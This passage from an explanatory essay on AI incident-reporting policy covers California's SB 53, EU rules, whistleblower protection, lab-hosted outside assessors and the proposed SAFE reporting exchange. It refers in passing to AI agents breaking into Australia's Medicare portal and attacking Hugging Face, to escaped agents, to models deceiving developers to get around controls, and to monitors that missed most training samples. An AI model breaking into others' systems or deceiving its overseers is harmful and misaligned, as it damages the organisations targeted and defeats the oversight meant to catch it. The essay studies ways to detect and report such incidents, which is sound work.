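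Elsewhere such rules are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend serious incident reporting, and 78 confirmed gaps. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the country had 45 provisions on AI, only two of which covered reporting.

California defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer usually has to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

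The EU's duty also covers only incidents that cause serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to include near misses and minor incidents. Including them would reveal harms that look trivial one at a time, as Reynard's staff found with pilots' reports, but someone would have to read all the reports.

The fines differ greatly in their effect. The AI firm in the earlier worked example would stay silent unless a and m together exceeded about $5 million, so a $1 million fine could not make it report even if discovery were certain. For a firm the size of Anthropic, $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue. But if the firm in the example had $10 billion in revenue, the EU could fine it $300 million, and a 1 in 60 chance of discovery would be enough to make it report. These calculations leave out other losses that follow discovery, such as Cruise's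 loss of its permits.

Nobody can yet judge California's law by its results. The state's emergency services office, which receives the reports, must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, and that should provide the first official count. Until then, the reports are exempt from public records requests. A developer could therefore obey the law without any other laboratory learning about a fault it reported, so the report would do little to prevent the same fault elsewhere.

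Reporting laws have had some success in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by a further 13%.

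Car makers also found ways to avoid disclosing defects when the federal rules on disclosure were vague. They denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same faults regulators had identified.

### Silence that nobody can detect

A fine for failing to report an incident deters a firm only if somebody else might discover the incident. Identity theft eventually shows up on a bank statement, and the victim complains, but when an AI agent misbehaves in a test, the only trace may be in the developer's records.

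Even developers may not have looked at all of their own records. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases OpenAI published. Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one of four incidents. Data from Transluce, an independent evaluator, later moved the date of the earliest known activity by such agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

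A developer that checks a fifth of its records could report every incident it knows about and still miss most of what happened. A duty to report known incidents also gives the firm a reason to check less, as liability does. Lawmakers could avoid this by also requiring firms to keep records for a set period and search them. *Deviant Machines* proposes that developers count the cases their safeguards contained as well as the failures, which would at least show outsiders how hard each firm was looking for incidents.

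### Reports from users, researchers and employees

Governments can also collect reports from people who risk less by reporting than the firm does. American regulators learn about pesticide harms from poison control centres, doctors and laboratories as well as manufacturers. Wei and Heim think AI may need a similar network because its harms are just as scattered. Psychiatrists and crisis lines, for example, could report cases of delusions that grew during long conversations with a chatbot. Some developers have no form for users to report harm, although California's law provides a channel for the public.

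Researchers find faults that users don't notice, but they may break a firm's terms of use while looking. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which is about a channel for reporting flaws in AI systems, discusses legal safe harbours for researchers who act in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended similar protection for outside evaluators.

Employees know the most about what happens inside an AI firm, but SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Someone who learned that a chatbot was harming teenagers one at a time would therefore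 have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups.

The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect contractors, who do much of the testing of AI models.

Protection lowers c for the employee and raises a for the firm, because managers who hide a fault must consider that any of their staff might report it. But it does not give the employee a positive reason to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does this by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

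The AI engineer in the worked example faced an expected cost of $10,000 from reporting. If California paid her a tenth of a $1 million fine, she would get $100,000, so reporting would pay if she thought her chance of an award was better than one in ten. SB 53 offers no reward. A reward might also tempt an employee to let a fault grow worse, or not tell her own firm about it, in the hope of a larger payment.

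### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

In late 2026 two developers let outside groups examine their work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto it. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

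An assessor who sees the records makes hidden incidents more likely to come out, which raises *a* without any new law. She has no product to protect, so *g* is close to zero for her. Her main worry is losing access, and METR admitted that this worry influenced how it drafted its report on Hugging Face.

How the assessors earn their money therefore matters. METR and Transluce are non-profits, and METR relies mainly on donations. Goodfire is a company that sells tools for examining how models work, and Anthropic is one of its investors. An assessor that hopes to sell something to a laboratory, or is partly owned by that laboratory's rival, has a financial interest in the findings even if nobody pays for the assessment.

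Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. National banks pay for their examiners through fees to the regulator, but they can't choose them or send them away, and they must hand over whatever the examiners ask for. A laboratory that invited its assessors can decline to renew the arrangement, perhaps just after an embarrassing report. But METR can publish its findings, while those of bank examiners are normally secret. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits every year, which should make it harder for a firm to avoid outside review altogether.

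### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The closest thing to an ASRS for AI is the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The draft appeared on 4 August. Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

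Members would report any incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects something is wrong. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the agent's instructions, actions and credentials. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a firm would have to report even if it believed the agent was in a simulation. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

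- As soon as possible, tell the organisations affected.
- Within 72 hours, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- Within four business days, send SAFE a confidential report.
- Within 30 days, publish a preliminary account, where security and legal constraints allow.
- Within 90 days, give an update on repairs.

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, so these rules would have made a difference there. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. Its members included companies such as Visa and Capital One, which are more likely to be harmed by a rogue agent than to build one, and so have good reason to want reports from others. The nuclear operators' institute worked partly because every company that ran a reactor belonged to it.

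SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the alliance moved on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the ASRS as a model and promises to focus on learning rather than blame. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent, which records the agent's actions, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. That comparison confuses two parts of aviation safety. Investigators read flight recorders after an accident whether or not anyone cooperates, but the ASRS depends on pilots choosing to report what they did, and it gives them immunity for doing so.

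SAFE offers no immunity. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a victim's lawyers could demand the logs that members preserve for SAFE. An Nvidia security executive said there had been little resistance, because security teams already share information about attacks. But those teams mostly describe attacks by criminals on their own firms, whereas a SAFE report would often describe harm that the firm's own product did to others.

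Voluntary schemes have failed even when they offered more protection than this. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined the confidential scheme that NASA runs for them, according to a 2022 federal audit that Wei and Heim cite. They doubt that the aviation model suits AI any better. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their staff have almost no unions of the kind that negotiated protection for air traffic controllers under ATSAP.

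### A pilot's criticism of SAFE

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who formerly worked for the United Nations Development Programme, once flew through a corner of restricted airspace in California. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he heard a clearance. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he says he reported the incident to the ASRS because NASA could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome.

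He likes the idea of SAFE but says it has no equivalent of NASA. Companies would run SAFE, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He also worries that the lessons will stay among members. He wants the reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public, as with the ASRS, with narrow exceptions that outsiders can review. He argues that a company should be able to correct mistakes in an account of its failure but not decide alone whether the public sees it.

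A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI firms the same after a summer of escaped agents. He added that controllers can see on radar when an aircraft strays, even if nobody reports it, whereas the public knew nothing about the agents until companies chose to talk. He asked what SAFE could offer in place of that visibility. Accascina called this a very good point and answered only that SAFE would provide a shared record where none exists.

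### Whether firms should get immunity

Flores's objection is stronger when we account for shared fate. A pilot who gets immunity still has an excellent reason to fly carefully, because a bad enough mistake will kill her. The FAA can therefore waive her suspension without making her reckless. An AI firm has no such reason, and fear of punishment may be one of the main things that makes it careful. Immunity would therefore put the public at more risk in AI than in aviation, and benefit it less.

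Aviation's experience with companies supports that worry. An FAA programme has long waived fines for airlines that disclose their violations and fix them promptly. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for several days, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor, and six turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. Southwest abused the programme even though an airline has far more at stake in a crash than an AI firm has in most of its failures.

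Without some protection for firms that report, the government may never learn about their failures. It cannot punish a firm for failures that nobody discovers, so it gives up very little by reducing the penalty when the firm reports them. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year that only it can see at first. If it stays silent, outsiders discover one of them and it pays a $10 million fine, so silence costs it an average of $100,000 per incident.

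If the government instead charged $100,000 for each incident the firm reported, the firm would pay the same $10 million in total, and the public would learn about all 100. This is Kaplow and Shavell's argument, and it requires the government to reduce the penalty for reported incidents but not to waive it. Reporting also loses the firm customers, so in practice the government would have to charge less, or a neutral body would have to keep the firm's name confidential. Neither change would persuade a firm to report a fault that earns it $50 million a year.

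The discount on fines should not reduce what victims receive, since they never agreed to it. Engineers also need not get the same terms as their employer. An engineer who reports her own honest mistake could have the full immunity a pilot gets, while the firm still pays a reduced fine and compensates anyone it has hurt.
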